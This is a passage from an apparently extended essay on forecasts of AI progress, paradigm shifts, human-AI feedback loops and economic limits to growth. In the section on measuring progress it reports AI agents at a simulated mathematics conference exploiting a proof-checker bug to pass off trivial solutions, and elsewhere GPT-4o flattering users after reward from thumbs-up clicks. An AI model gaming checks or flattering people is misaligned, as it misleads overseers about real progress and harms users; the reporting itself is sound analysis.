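Here a₀ is a starting level. Wave i eventually adds aᵢ systems and grows fastest in year mᵢ. A larger wᵢ makes the wave slower and longer. They found three waves.

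| Wave | Fastest growth | Systems added in the end | Main period |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1957 | 15 | 1950–1965 |
| Second | 1993 | 63 | 1967–2020 |
| Third | 2024 | 1,665 | 2009–2040 |

Jin and colleagues forecast that deep learning, the current wave, will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless researchers make a fundamental theoretical advance. They estimate that it grew fastest around 2024. As a check, they fitted a single logistic curve to the number of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv from 2008 to 2023, and this also put the fastest growth at around 2024. They conclude that the singularity will not come in the foreseeable future.

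The three waves fit the data closely, but this is weaker evidence against Kurzweil than Jin and colleagues suggest. They present it as a refutation because an exponential fits the total number of systems far worse. Yet Kurzweil also stacks S-curves, and the fitted ceilings rise from 15 to 63 to 1,665, as one would expect from his law of accelerating returns. Jin and colleagues also tried a log-periodic power law, a model that Sornette and others developed for financial bubbles, in which growth accelerates towards a critical date. It fitted the total almost exactly as well as the three waves did. The Akaike information criterion, which combines closeness of fit with a penalty for extra parameters, was 168.6 for the waves and 168.9 for the power law, a difference too small to favour either model. The waves fitted clearly better for academic systems alone, but for the field as a whole, data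 up to 2023 could not show whether growth was about to level off or was heading for a critical date.

The forecast also depends on a ceiling inferred from the lower half of the curve, since the data end just before the estimated midpoint. The published uncertainty bands do not account for how uncertain that ceiling is, because they use a formula for straight-line regression.

As of 2026, the forecast has hardly been tested. By the fitted curve, the number of new systems per year should now be only about 8 per cent below its peak, and should not fall to half the peak until 2032. Measures of what AI can do show no sign of a slowdown. Patel points out that an AI system solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 88 hours, when two years earlier such systems could barely manage a school competition. Genewein and colleagues mention the translation of a 500,000-line program into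 another programming language in under two weeks, and METR's estimate for Anthropic is that progress has roughly doubled in pace. These gains don't refute the forecast, because it is about the number of systems, and a system that does the work of ten earlier ones still counts as one.

Almost any outcome will fit the three-wave account unless forecasters agree in advance on what counts as a new wave, and this weakness may matter more. If growth continues past 2035, defenders of the account can say that a theoretical advance must have started a fourth wave. Researchers already disagree about language models, which Jin and colleagues treat as an extension of deep learning and Dhar treats as the start of a new paradigm.

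Even if invention in AI did plateau, its effects would continue, and much of the economic change could come after the slowdown. Better hardware and more efficient software could keep cutting the cost of running a fixed AI workload fourfold a year, a rate Genewein and colleagues consider conservative. They calculate that work costing a billion dollars in computing today would then cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten.

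### Whether AI can find the next paradigm

In Kurzweil's history, people found each new paradigm. If AI can find the next one, the gaps between paradigms could become much shorter. Genewein and colleagues treat a paradigm shift as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which they define as a system more capable than large organisations of people. The other routes are larger models and more computing power, large groups of cooperating AI agents, and recursive self-improvement. Progress on any of the four can help the others. A shift might bring, for instance, hardware modelled on the brain or models that learn from the start by acting instead of from text. Genewein and colleagues call such shifts "near impossible" to predict, and expect researchers to search harder for them if present methods stop improving.

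Superintelligence might not require a new paradigm. AIXI, a theoretical ideal of intelligence, weighs every computable world it might be in and plans accordingly. It cannot run on any real computer, but predicting text on a vast scale can be seen as a rough approximation to part of it. Genewein and colleagues see this as some reason to think the current paradigm has no fundamental barrier to superintelligence, though they call the argument incomplete and inconclusive.

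One possible obstacle they raise is that current models, which learn from concepts people have already formed, may be unable to form fundamentally new ones from raw observation. The report illustrates this "abstraction barrier" with a hypothetical modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only pre-Newtonian science in it. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity. Nobody has run the experiment, and people themselves took centuries to get there. But if the barrier is real, AI could greatly speed up work within a paradigm and still depend on people for the next one.

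Patel doubts that AI research needs new concepts of that kind. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Mathematicians mainly want theories that deepen their understanding, and care about individual conjectures as a way to get them, whereas AI laboratories mainly want whatever makes training work better. Deep learning has needed little new theory in the past fifteen years. Persistent trial and error is therefore more useful to the laboratories than to mathematicians.

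Patel's main example is the transformer, published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because many had already seen the value of its central component, attention. If recombining known parts was enough to start the current paradigm, an AI that knows many fields and never tires might well find the next one.

This looks easier in hindsight than it was, because in 2015 there were many other known parts and nobody knew which to combine. A machine can try far more combinations than people can, but it also has to recognise the right one. That is hard because a new paradigm often starts out worse than the old one. Dhar's example is Copernican astronomy, which at first could not explain some planetary motions that the older theory could. Neural networks were the weaker method in many applications for decades, so a search that kept only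 the best-scoring methods at the time would have discarded them.

Researchers can guard against this by comparing how fast each method improves with more computing power, instead of how well it performs now. Such comparisons may still mislead at small scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few changes that help more at larger scale. If the next paradigm also helps more at larger scale, small experiments could miss it, and laboratories cannot run thousands of large ones.

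### Better data or better models

Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, also tested how much of recent progress came from better data and how much from better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published recipe for building a language model and one public collection of text. They then trained small models on combinations of these recipes and collections and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* reports that better data cut the computing power needed for a given score 12-fold over the period, while better models cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 15-fold, well below the 44-fold product of the two figures, so some of the gains overlap.

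Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. Its main contribution was probably to make very large training runs possible, since runs at that scale tend to fail in many ways that experiments with small models cannot detect. Small models also benefit more from carefully chosen data, because they have less capacity to waste. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* supports at least the claim that changes to the core method have been modest. Its second version estimates that, apart from the transformer, they have brought perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018.

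This looks like normal work within a paradigm, and AI could take over much of it. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han that automated researchers could try different ways of selecting data and see which gives the better model. But most of the collections in the study were selections from the same crawl of the web, and filtering a fixed set of pages probably yields a gain only once. In the logistic example with a ceiling of 100, doubling the growth rate brings x to 80 at time 6 instead of time 12 but doesn't raise the ceiling. If AI speeds up only this kind of research, the current paradigm will reach its limits sooner.

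Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* describes how AI might raise the ceiling instead. An AI that excelled at AI research could look for a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. A few months of messy real-world data would then be enough. A trained network generalises badly, so one trained on chess is of little use for Go, but the same learning algorithm can master both games. A better algorithm found on artificial tasks could therefore work on real ones. This is plausible, and it would be a paradigm shift by almost any definition, but the argument depends on having an AI good enough at research to find the algorithm.

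### Choosing what to measure

An automated search also needs a defined goal. When Patel argued that AI research has plenty of checkable measures of progress, Cindy Wu objected on X that "climbing a metric involves defining it". Wu argued that most of the work of building general AI is turning a vague goal into a measure that a system can pursue without gaming it, and that Patel had skipped over this.

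Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that good measures already exist. Pretraining can be measured by how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Patel also suggests measures that are "agnostic" about the paradigm: how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it can solve, and how quickly it could work out general relativity if it had read nothing written after 1700.

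How well a model predicts text is of limited use as a measure in the search for a new paradigm, because the current paradigm optimises for it. Patel and Han could not use it to compare models trained on different collections of text, so they used benchmarks instead, and the choice affected their results. One model recipe, NeoX, did worse than GPT-2 on the benchmarks in the largest runs but better at predicting text. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes legal opinions, patents and computer code, scored badly, probably because the benchmarks mostly test ordinary English prose. According to Dwarkesh Podcast, other benchmarks would have given very different numbers. Patel and Han met much the same difficulty that Wu describes, even within a single paradigm.

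The test with general relativity is almost the same as the thought experiment about the abstraction barrier. Passing it would be impressive, but if every current system fails completely, researchers cannot use the scores to develop a better one. Counting solved problems gives more frequent feedback but encourages cheating. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which an AI agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, although some protested and tried to alert the organisers. A simple count of solved problems would have included these false solutions as progress.

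Patel's better reply is that real advances show up on many measures at once. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it also proved good at generating text and images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems. A trick that exploits one test should not help much with the others, so a laboratory that uses many unrelated tests can catch most false advances. Using many tests helps more with confirming a discovery than with finding one, but it weakens Wu's objection because no single measure has to be right.

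An unseen video game is probably the best of Patel's candidate tests. People still learn new games much faster than AI does, the score rises gradually as a system improves, and the test doesn't depend on how the system works inside. However, somebody has to keep making new games and check that the system wins by learning to play them.

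## How people and AI systems change each other through use

So far, it is mostly people who make those new games and choose the other goals of AI research. But they now work with AI systems for much of the day, which affects how they work and which problems they attempt. Researchers use the term "human-AI coevolution" for this process, in which people's behaviour shapes AI systems that in turn change how people behave. If the effect is strong in both directions, nobody can forecast the course of AI from the technology alone.

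### Partners that improve together

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) compared the partnership he hoped for between people and computers to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which cannot live without each other. He had logged his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, which included finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements so that he could compare them. He also found that what he chose to attempt depended, to an embarrassing extent, on how much clerical work it would take. He observed only himself, but if clerical work limits what people try to find out, a machine that takes over that work will change the questions they ask.

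In Licklider's partnership, people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while machines do the routine work. He expected this arrangement to be temporary. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", and machines would probably outdo the brain at most things eventually. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much military thinking on their own before 1980, which left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it. Licklider added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. His paper, one of the founding papers on working with computers, is therefore compatible with the partnership ending in a singularity.

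Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, treated a person's tools, language, methods and training as one system, in which a change to any part makes new changes possible elsewhere. His example in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963) is an imaginary typewriter with a stylus that copies passages from earlier drafts. Faster copying makes text easier to rearrange, which changes how the writer composes. The writer can write down thoughts in any order and sort them later, follow more complicated trains of thought, and keep files that used to be too much trouble.

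*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) proposed starting with tools for computer programmers, largely because the researchers were programmers themselves. They could use each improvement to build the next one, which Engelbart called the "regenerative" feature of the plan. This is a form of recursive self-improvement in which people are part of the process. Engelbart expected gains comparable to those in travel since the horse and the sailboat, but he had no estimate of whether each gain would speed up the next enough to keep the process accelerating. Anthropic's engineers follow a similar plan when they use the current Claude to help build the next one, except that the tool now does most of the programming.

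### One turn of the loop at a time

Engelbart's researchers would change their tools on purpose, but most people who change AI systems today do so without noticing, by choosing a film or a route. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a feedback loop in recommenders, the systems that suggest products, posts, songs and directions. A company trains a model on users' choices, the model's suggestions influence their next choices, and those choices are used in the next round of training. Librarians and friends have always influenced what people choose, but a recommender reaches far more people, records each person's responses, and can learn from them with little human oversight.

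A small example with invented numbers shows what each round does. Suppose a listener, left alone, would play 60 per cent jazz and 40 per cent folk, and that this taste never changes. The listener takes half of all tracks from a recommender that favours the more-played genre, suggesting the two in proportion to the squares of their shares in the latest data. In the first round it suggests jazz 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 69 per cent of the time. Total listening is then about 65 per cent jazz, halfway between 69 and the listener's own 60, and the company retrains the recommender on that result.

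| Round | Jazz in the training data | Jazz in the suggestions | Jazz in all listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 69% | 65% |
| 2 | 65% | 77% | 68% |
| 3 | 68% | 82% | 71% |
| 4 | 71% | 86% | 73% |
| Long run | 75% | 90% | 75% |

The loop settles at 75 per cent jazz, so the listener's preference for jazz looks much stronger in the company's data than it is. Without the recommender, this listener would go straight back to 60 per cent. But if hearing more jazz had shifted the listener's own taste to 75 per cent, the loop would settle at about 86 per cent, and switching off the recommender would not bring the old taste back. The result also depends on the recommender's design, since one that simply matched the shares in the data would have left everything at 60 per cent.

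It is harder to establish whether real recommenders narrow people's tastes. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) simulated shoppers based on Amazon purchase records. They found that the feedback loop made each person's purchases more varied but concentrated total demand on a few popular items. Four months later, much the same team partly reversed this finding in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), using data on 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 listeners on the music service Last.fm. Simulated users who followed suggestions more often could still end up with more varied consumption than those who followed them less. But when the researchers fixed how often users followed suggestions, each user's consumption became less varied over time, with every recommender and in both datasets.

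The recommenders may not be the only cause of the decline in variety, because how often simulated users followed suggestions mainly affected the level of variety and not its later decline. When these users chose for themselves, 40 per cent of their options came from the most popular items and another 40 per cent from their own past favourites, so their tastes might narrow even without recommendations.

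Some feedback loops correct themselves. In 2017, navigation apps sent so many drivers off congested highways and through the small town of Leonia, New Jersey, that residents could not get out of their driveways. Such apps learn from travel times, which reflect congestion, so their next suggestions can account for it. Predictive policing lacks this correction. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation by Ensign and others in which a program sends officers to the districts with the most recorded crime. The officers find more crime there because that is where they are looking, and the new records lead the program to send them back. The data don't include the crimes that officers missed elsewhere. Giving less weight to crimes found through heavier policing can repair the loop, but someone has to notice the problem and make that change.

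To measure a real feedback loop, researchers would need to know what a platform suggested at each turn, how people reacted, and when the company retrained the model. Platforms own these data and rarely share them. Even the best experiments tend to measure only one direction of the loop. Twitter, for example, kept some users on a timeline that showed the newest posts first, and found that its personalised timeline amplified political messages, especially from mainstream right-wing parties. The experiment did not measure how users' reactions changed the algorithm.

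### How the loop reaches language models

Language models learn from people, first through the text they are trained on. Companies then pay people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, and use its scores to adjust the language model. The raters' tastes therefore shape how the language model behaves.

Ordinary users also supply ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter people and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

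Users then influenced the same model by protesting its removal. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, it dropped GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users objected, some of them as if they had lost a companion, and within about a day the company agreed to restore the old model for paying subscribers. It soon made GPT-5 warmer too. In February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. The protest had kept the model available for only six more months, but it probably had a more lasting influence through what OpenAI learned about the tone people want.

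People sometimes reward AI behaviour that is bad for them. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a review of the mental-health risks, summarises a study by Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. They found that flattering answers were common across the leading models and made people less willing to take responsibility and repair their quarrels. The same answers made people trust the model more, prefer it and depend on it more. A company that trains its models on user approval will therefore tend to get more flattery. As in the policing example, the data omit the harm, because a thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer but not that the user then failed to apologise to a friend.

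Models also influence their successors, because people publish AI-written text and companies collect it for later training. If a phrase appears in one text in a thousand, a random sample of a thousand texts will miss it 37 per cent of the time. A model trained on that sample may never produce the phrase, in which case it will be missing from the next sample as well. Over many rounds rare material disappears, which researchers call model collapse. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes that fully closed loops, in which models train only on model output, do degrade, but that no practical system has to run one. Developers can keep adding material from outside, though nobody has established how much they need.

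### What people pick up from machines

The best experimental evidence for the human half of the loop comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024). Glickman and Sharot showed 50 people sets of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. They then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65 per cent of the time.

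A new group of people started with no overall bias, answering "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. They then judged 300 more sets, and after each answer they saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the network disagreed with them, they switched about a third of the time. Their first answers, given before they saw the network's, also drifted, from 51 per cent "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61 per cent in the last. First answers did not drift this way when people took the network's place.

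The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were so inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with 3 per cent of them switched to "more sad", its bias was also 3 per cent. When the labels were random except for the same slight tilt towards "more sad", it classified every set as "more sad". Always giving the more common answer is the best strategy when there is nothing else to learn. The imaginary jazz recommender similarly exaggerates by favouring whatever is ahead.

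Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but this experiment tested only one round of the feedback loop, because nobody retrained the network on the second group's answers. The participants also had little reason to care about the faces, and they were not told who was right. Doctors or engineers who find out when they are wrong may well resist the system's influence for longer. The effect can also be beneficial, since people who worked with an accurate system became more accurate themselves.

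AI programs seem to have changed how professionals play the board game Go. Minkyu Shin and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), used a Go program to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The moves improved markedly after programs surpassed the best players in 2016. Players also made more moves that were new for the position, and these were better than earlier novelties. Because a program graded the moves, some of the improvement may only reflect players coming to play like programs. But the programs beat even the best players, so playing more like them is probably a real improvement. In a field without clear wins and losses, it would be much harder to distinguish learning from imitation.

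People pick up vocabulary from chatbots. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues, in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, analysed about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes. Words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common in speech after its release. Some speakers were presumably reading scripts written with a chatbot's help, though this is less likely in conversational podcasts. The new vocabulary is harmless, but its spread shows that people can pick up a model's habits and keep them when they are not using it. Transcripts of their talks can then become training data for later models.

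### A model with three variables

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, try to capture both halves of the loop in three equations. H is people's cognitive capacity, Q is the quality of the data that people and AI produce together, and M is the capability of AI models. The number u, from 0 to 1, is how much of their thinking people hand over to AI. With some constants merged, the version they simulate is:

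dH/dt = a·(1 − u) − b·u·H + r_H

dQ/dt = c·H − d·u·M + r_Q

dM/dt = g·Q − f·u·M + r_M

People gain capacity by thinking for themselves and lose it by handing that work to AI. Capable people produce good data, which improves the models. AI-written text lowers the quality of the data and holds back models that train on it. The three r terms stand for outside help from education, careful data selection, and better model design.

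Wu and colleagues describe three regimes. When people rely on AI only a little, all three quantities grow. With moderate reliance and enough outside help, they settle at an acceptable level. With heavy reliance and little help, people's capacity and the quality of data decline, and the models settle in a "low-diversity state". Wu and colleagues claim that at a critical value of u, the good state becomes unstable and the system tips into the bad one.

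Their equations do not behave that way. For every u above zero, they have exactly one point at which all three quantities stop changing, and it is always stable. With every constant set to 1 and no outside help, H and Q settle at (1 − u)/u and M at (1 − u)/u².

| u | H and Q | M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

As reliance on AI increases, everything gets worse gradually. At low values of u, growth looks endless only because the resting point is far away. Wu and colleagues mark the threshold on their graph where the curve for Q bends most sharply, but nothing becomes unstable there.

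The model also leaves out much of what it is meant to explain. M does not appear in the equation for H, and u is set outside the model, so improvements in AI never lead people to rely on it more. No variable measures diversity, so the "low-diversity" label is an interpretation of low values of Q and M. In these equations, better model design, one of the three remedies the paper recommends, raises capability only temporarily. Better AI models degrade the data more, until capability returns to its earlier level and the data are worse than before.

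A simulation can show whether certain assumptions are enough to produce an outcome, but not whether those assumptions are true. In this case, they were not enough to produce a tipping point. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing their work as a conceptual framework and estimating none of the constants from data. Their predictions are more useful because other researchers can test them. One is that people who rely more on AI will write with a less varied vocabulary. The study of talks and podcasts can't confirm or rule this out, since a few words can become fashionable while overall variety stays the same.

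### When machines supply the training signal

People's choices can steer AI only while AI systems keep learning from people, and much of the recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers can be checked without a human rater. Chen and colleagues describe systems such as Absolute Zero and R-Zero, in which a model learns by inventing and solving its own problems, without any tasks written by people. Go programs went through this change years ago. The early AlphaGo learned partly from human games, while its successors learned by playing against themselves. Professional players still learn from these programs. If language models go the same way, people will keep adapting to AI, but AI will largely stop adapting to them.

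Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. To improve, a system needs a signal showing which of its attempts were better. Chen and colleagues write that every such loop rests on the claim that "some signal can substitute for human judgment". In Go, the signal comes from rules that people wrote long ago, and in coding it comes from tests, many of them written by people. Even a system that starts without human tasks is built on a model trained on human text. On this account, the "self" includes a good deal of other people's work.

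That is true, but it is a weaker answer to the objection than it seems. Having written a model's training data gives people no say in what the model learns next. To keep steering AI, people have to contribute something that the loop continues to depend on.

One thing people might contribute to AI systems is fresh information. Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, and points out that many AI agents working on a problem are usually copies with the same training. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment that supports the comparison. Models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount that changed from one round to the next fell by 55 per cent, and the models were mostly rewording. A single outside check in the third round led them to make larger changes again. Chen and colleagues also find that self-improvement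 works best with formal proof checkers, then with running code, then with AI judges, and worst with a model's own confidence. This is good evidence that loops need outside input, but it gives little reason to think the input must come from people.

Judgement about research is a better candidate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one question each. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with over half of the model budget unspent. AI reviewers had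 pointed out many of the flaws that the researchers later found, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had their own ideas about how to answer the questions. A second agent, built on another company's model, failed in much the same ways on one of the papers, so the failures probably didn't come from one system's design. But newer models have since replaced both, and the failures of judgement seen in mid-2026 may not last. Chen and colleagues report a similar gap on a smaller scale. Instructions for recurring tasks raised agents' success rate by 16 percentage points when people wrote them, but made no measurable difference when language models did.

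People can also steer AI with very little input. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly chooses its own question and produces a finished paper without any research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers low on novelty and generality. However, the kind of research the agent did changed with the one or two sentences that set its research area. People contribute a tiny share of such a project's words or hours, but their contribution still determines what the project is about. So when people supply a smaller share of training data, their influence does not necessarily fall by as much.

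Training models on checkable answers changes who influences them. Millions of people shape a recommender by using it, and anyone with a ChatGPT account can rate its responses. Far fewer people write the tests and practice tasks for a model that learns from checkable answers, and most of them work for or sell to a handful of companies. The public still has some influence as customers, as when OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after users objected to its removal, and companies have reason to follow what customers come to want. But customers mainly influence the products they see, and have much less influence on a model that a company uses only for its own research.

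The link between people and AI systems would break altogether if systems chose their own goals and rewrote their own definition of "better" without anyone checking. Chen and colleagues found little work of this kind. In nearly all the papers they surveyed, an automatic signal guides improvement, but people still audit the outcome. They add that their survey covers only published research, and that the companies closest to automating the whole process keep much of that work private.

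## How human needs shift, and whether that slows growth

Customers influence AI mainly through what they pay for, which changes as technology does. If AI makes some things very cheap, people may spend their money on other things, including some that AI does badly. Economic growth would then depend on how quickly those other things improve.

People can need something without wanting it or being able to pay for it. Someone with undiagnosed diabetes, for example, can need insulin without wanting it. A want is anything a person desires, useful or not, and market demand consists of the wants people can pay for. Companies respond to demand, so sales and usage figures are only indirect evidence of what people need.

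### How a tool changes its task

IBM researchers John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson, who studied how people use computers, described one source of new needs, the task-artifact cycle. Designers build a tool, or artifact, for an existing task. The tool makes some ways of working easier and others harder, which changes the task. The changed task has requirements that the tool does not meet, so designers build another. According to *Integrating Development of Task and Object Models*, an article on software design, tasks set requirements for new systems, and the finished systems create constraints or opportunities for the tasks.

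The spreadsheet went through this cycle at least twice. In the 1970s, an accountant who wanted to forecast profits typically used a paper ledger, with a row for each item and a column for each month. To see what would happen if sales fell, the accountant had to recalculate and rewrite every figure that depended on sales. In 1979, Dan Bricklin's program VisiCalc put the ledger on a screen and let a cell hold a formula, so changing one number updated every result that depended on it. Winograd (1996), in *The Spreadsheet*, argues that this ease changed the nature of the work. Analysts could now try one set of assumptions after another and use each result to choose the next.

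People who worked this way soon wanted more than VisiCalc offered. Mitch Kapor, who knew the market well, gave them much of what they wanted in Lotus 1-2-3, released in 1983. According to The Wall Street Journal (2019), Lotus 1-2-3 added charts, adjustable column widths and a macro language for simple programming. Macros, which nobody with a paper ledger had needed, changed the task a second time, because financial experts who did not think of themselves as programmers began to write templates that their colleagues could use for complicated work. Spreadsheets also spread beyond finance. Professors used them to grade courses, builders used them to track materials, and developers made new kinds whose cells held images or sounds.

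*Theoretical Foundation for Research in Communication using Information and Communication Technology Devices* (2013), a review of research on healthcare, predicts that the cycle will continue almost forever, because each new device changes the work it was meant to support. The spreadsheet only partly fits this prediction, because needs can keep changing after a design has settled. Its uses multiplied, but the grid of cells and formulas is still much as Bricklin designed it, and Winograd called the underlying idea exceptionally durable.

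Designers generally don't wait to find out what users need, so the cycle is less likely to slow technology down. Carroll (1988), in *Evaluation, Description and Invention*, described a "race" between what computers could do and what people could comfortably use. In 1981 Carroll's group began to study secretaries who were learning word processing. Before the researchers had finished, electronic mail and computer conferencing arrived and raised far more varied problems. Similarly, by the time a 1979 experiment confirmed that programmers remember well-structured code better than convoluted code, structured programming was already standard practice. Carroll noted that new products had generally led the research on users, and cited Apple's Macintosh as a recent example. In computing, changing needs affected what engineers built next but did little to limit what the machines could do.

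### Old desires and new requirements

Some critics of the singularity idea see technology as a proxy for human interests, which they think are rather finite. On this view, a new invention mostly gives people another way to satisfy an old desire. Chance may affect the details, but a society's values and economy steer the technology it builds in a fairly predictable direction.

This conflicts with the task-artifact cycle less than it seems, because the critics are talking about people's ends, while Carroll and Rosson are talking about the means. A telephone and a chatbot can both serve a wish for company as old as our species, while the requirements for a good chatbot keep changing. Even if people have only a few basic ends, demand need not run out. People can eat only so much, but there is no obvious point at which they have had enough years of good health. Other ends are competitive. If AI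 improves every job application, each applicant needs a still better one to stand out.

The critics' argument is therefore more useful for predicting the direction of technology than whether growth will end. It also assumes that people's basic goals stay the same, and von Neumann worried that they might change.

### What people ask chatbots to do

Companies that run chatbots can see how people's requests change. In September 2025, economists including Aaron Chatterji of OpenAI and David Deming of Harvard published *How People Use ChatGPT*. They used AI models to classify about 1.1 million messages sent from May 2024 onwards, without anyone reading them.

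| Type of message | Share in mid-2024 | Share in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to work | 53% | 73% |
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help, including programming | 12% | 5% |

The first row overlaps with the others, because people ask for guidance or help with writing both at work and at home. A falling share didn't usually mean less use. Messages about work rose from 213 million to 716 million a day, but their share fell because other messages rose eightfold. Technical help probably dropped because programmers moved to specialised coding tools, which the study did not cover.

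The shift away from work came mainly from existing users, whose requests changed over time. A shift caused by new users with different interests would have shown only that ChatGPT had reached more kinds of people. Carroll and Rosson would expect existing users to find new uses for a tool, although OpenAI was also improving the product throughout the year.

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports based on samples of about a million conversations with Claude, shows changes over even shorter periods. The share of conversations in which people handed over a whole task with little discussion rose from 27 per cent at the start of 2025 to 39 per cent in August. But by November, collaborative conversations were ahead again, at 52 per cent compared with 45 per cent for all forms of delegation. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal uses grew from 35 to 42 per cent of conversations.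 Use also became more varied, with the ten most common tasks falling from 24 to 19 per cent of the total.

Each dataset covers one company's users and counts messages or conversations instead of money or benefit. Still, both show that how people use AI can change noticeably within a few months. But the uses that grew most in the ChatGPT study, looking things up and getting help outside work, serve purposes that people had long before computers. This gives some support to the view that people have only a few basic ends.

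### Why money moves to what stays scarce

When machines make one thing cheap, people may spend the savings on something else. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as when it was written, while a factory worker produces far more than before. Musicians' pay still has to rise roughly in line with pay elsewhere, or few people would become musicians. Concerts therefore get more expensive relative to manufactured goods, and if people still want to hear them, they spend a growing share of their income on them. The same applies to much of teaching and nursing. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, though it results from productivity rising elsewhere, which lets society as a whole afford more of everything.

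An example with two services shows how this can limit growth. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and produces only software and nursing care. People want the two in equal amounts, and extra units of one are useless without extra units of the other. At first, 50 people work in each service. AI then makes software workers more productive, while nurses' productivity stays the same, and workers can move freely between the two.

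| Productivity in software | Workers in software | Workers in nursing | Output of both services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 2 | 33 | 67 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 9 | 91 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1 | 99 | 1.98 |
| Software is free | 0 | 100 | 2 |

The first doubling of productivity in software raises output by a third. Raising software productivity from 10 to 100 times its starting level adds only 9 per cent, because almost everyone already works in nursing. Even if software needed no labour, output would be only twice what it was at the start, and any further growth would have to come from nursing.

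In their 2017 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones extended this reasoning to a whole economy that AI gradually automates. Cunningham and colleagues credit them with founding the economic study of recursive self-improvement. In their model, machines do some tasks and people do the rest, and more of one task cannot easily make up for less of another. As machines become cheaper, their tasks account for less of the total cost, and growth depends increasingly on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve".

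How severe this limit is depends on how readily people will accept more of the cheap service in place of the expensive one. The elasticity of substitution, here written σ, measures this, as it did for researchers and chips. In the example, σ is zero. If σ lies between zero and one, making software free multiplies output by

2^(1/(1−σ)).

This gives a factor of 2 when σ is zero, 4 when it is 0.5 and 32 when it is 0.8. When σ is one or more, there is no ceiling. Output is therefore limited to doubling only in the strictest case, and a moderate willingness to substitute raises the ceiling a great deal.

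Aghion, Jones and Jones also show how growth can continue when substitution is hard. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, but output can grow at a steady rate indefinitely and people still earn part of the income. In their model, growth explodes only under stronger conditions, such as machines taking over every task or automating the production of ideas. Whether AI causes explosive growth in this model depends more on how many tasks it can't do at all than on how good it is at its best tasks.

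### Six signs of an economic singularity

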